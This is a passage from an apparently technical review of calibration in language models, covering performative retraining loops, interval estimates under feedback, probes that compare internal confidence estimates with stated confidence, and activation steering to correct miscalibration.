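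The estimate also fails if the feedback changes, as Hardt points out, or if *a* drifts. Suppose a model's answers improve for unrelated reasons, and its success rate goes from 0.4 to 0.55 to 0.625. If its confidence follows the success rate, the formula gives *b* = 0.5, even though confidence had no effect on the answers. A control run without confidence training would show the same improvement, which would reveal the mistake.

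Nonlinear responses are harmless only if some transformation makes the update linear. If the response is linear in log-odds, the same calculation works on log-odds. For 0.9, 0.65 and 0.525, it then gives a limit of 0.46 instead of 0.40. A fourth round could show which version fits, but the log-odds version predicts 0.48 for that round and the untransformed version predicts 0.46, so telling them apart would take thousands of answers.

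When a model states its confidence before its answer, part of the feedback can be measured more directly. A program could insert a confidence of 0.3 and then 0.7 for the same questions, sample the answers, and divide the difference in success rates by 0.4 to estimate b, the change in success rate per unit of stated confidence. With 1,000 independent answers at each value, the standard error of b would be at most about 0.06. This measures how the written number affects the answer, but not how training affects it through shared weights.

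### How uncertainty accumulates through the loop

Each round of retraining uses a limited sample, so the new model has some error, which changes the data for the next round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how these errors accumulate and constructs 95% intervals that account for them.

In one dimension, let v be the variance that a round's own sampling adds, and Vₜ the total variance after t rounds. Then

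Vₜ₊₁ = b²Vₜ + v,

which approaches v/(1 − b²) when b is between −1 and 1. An interval based only on the latest sample is therefore too narrow. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 91% of the time when b is 0.5, and only 61% when b is 0.9. For models with several parameters, Gao and colleagues replace b with the matrix of derivatives of the retraining step.

They justify one kind of interval for the model that unlimited data would have produced after the same number of rounds, and a wider one for the stable model, because retraining may not have reached it yet. If the starting model is at most a distance B from the stable one, the extra margin after t rounds is Bρᵗ, where ρ is the contraction factor.

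These guarantees require strong assumptions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and the data must change smoothly with the parameters. Each round needs fresh, independent samples, and the sample size must be large while the number of rounds stays fixed. The interval for the stable model also requires the contraction condition of Perdomo and colleagues. The method uses the rate at which the probability of each data point changes with the parameters. If no formula for this rate is available, the method must estimate it from a correctly specified model and extra samples, with one slightly altered deployment for each parameter.

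Gao and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a language-model system. In that system, a small router sends each question to a fast or a slow mode of a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. The system draws five candidate responses per question, and the mode that produced the best one becomes the router's next training label. The router's choices therefore affect its own labels. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the right value.

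| Setting | Feedback strength near the stable point | Current model, ignoring inherited error | Current model, including inherited error | Stable model, interval from the first fit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Language-model router | 0.07 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Simulated school support | 0.13 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.4% |
| Simulated lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 88.8% | 94.7% | 4.4% |

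Inherited error mattered only under strong feedback, where the one-dimensional formula predicts coverage of about 89%, close to the 88.8% observed. The last column shows that a fit to the original model's data can have a valid interval for its own target and still miss the value the loop settles on.

The router has only five features, and its routing probabilities are known exactly. A similar analysis could suit a small confidence layer on top of a frozen model. It doesn't extend to training all the weights of a language model, because the loss isn't strongly convex in those weights and running billions of altered deployments would be impossible. A narrow interval also doesn't make the target right. A loop could settle on agreement with wrong answers, and better statistics would only estimate that end state more precisely.

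### A poor estimate or a poor report?

A model's stated confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones badly because its internal states contain no good estimate of its success, or because the stated number doesn't reflect the estimate they contain. Miao and Ungar (2026) test for the second possibility with linear probes in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it answered, to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80, averaged over groups of similar questions.

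Another probe predicted the stated confidence, but it used a nearly perpendicular direction in the activations (cosine below 0.04). Comparing ten directions for each quantity instead of one gave a similar result. The activations therefore contained a usable estimate that was largely unrelated to the number the model stated.

Miao and Ungar then used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. They collected activations under eleven prompts that pushed the stated confidence up or down, and subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence. Adding multiples of this difference to the activations (steering) moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics from 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%. For each question, they chose the multiple that would bring the stated confidence to the probe's prediction. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037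 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The model stated its confidence in a separate run, without solving the problem, so steering could not change its answers. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, accuracy fell, and stronger steering reduced it further. This is experimental evidence that changing a model's internal representation of confidence can change its success rate, although steering is a cruder intervention than training.

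The separate run has the drawback of giving every answer to a question the same confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that confidence stated after solving a problem usually distinguishes correct from incorrect answers better than confidence stated before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. Miao and Ungar's results are also limited to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers.

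*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's stated confidence can be wrong in scale alone or in ranking too. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, a probe and the stated confidence ranked answers about equally well (AUROC of 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Because only the scale was wrong, a fitted correction curve should repair most of the error. In the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691). A correction curve can't close that gap, because it can't separate answers that the model ranks wrongly.

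Calibration training may narrow the AUROC gap between a probe and a model's output-based confidence without closing it. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced Ma and colleagues' training method on Qwen3-8B and tested it on competition mathematics. The probe's AUROC exceeded that of the best output-based confidence measure by 0.143 before training and by 0.064 after. But the trained model's recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

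A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't assessed its own ability. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that saw only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where a probe worked, it did no better than this classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, including 9 of 11 on factual questions. Such a probe may have learned which kinds of question are hard. That information is useful for calibration but doesn't depend on the model's own processing.

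In the constant-confidence example, a probe that separated the two groups of questions perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90. The stated confidence of 0.5 would then be a poor report of the model's estimate, and steering or supervised confidence training could correct it. If no probe had an AUROC much above 0.50, the model would probably lack a good estimate, and changing how it reports confidence would not help.
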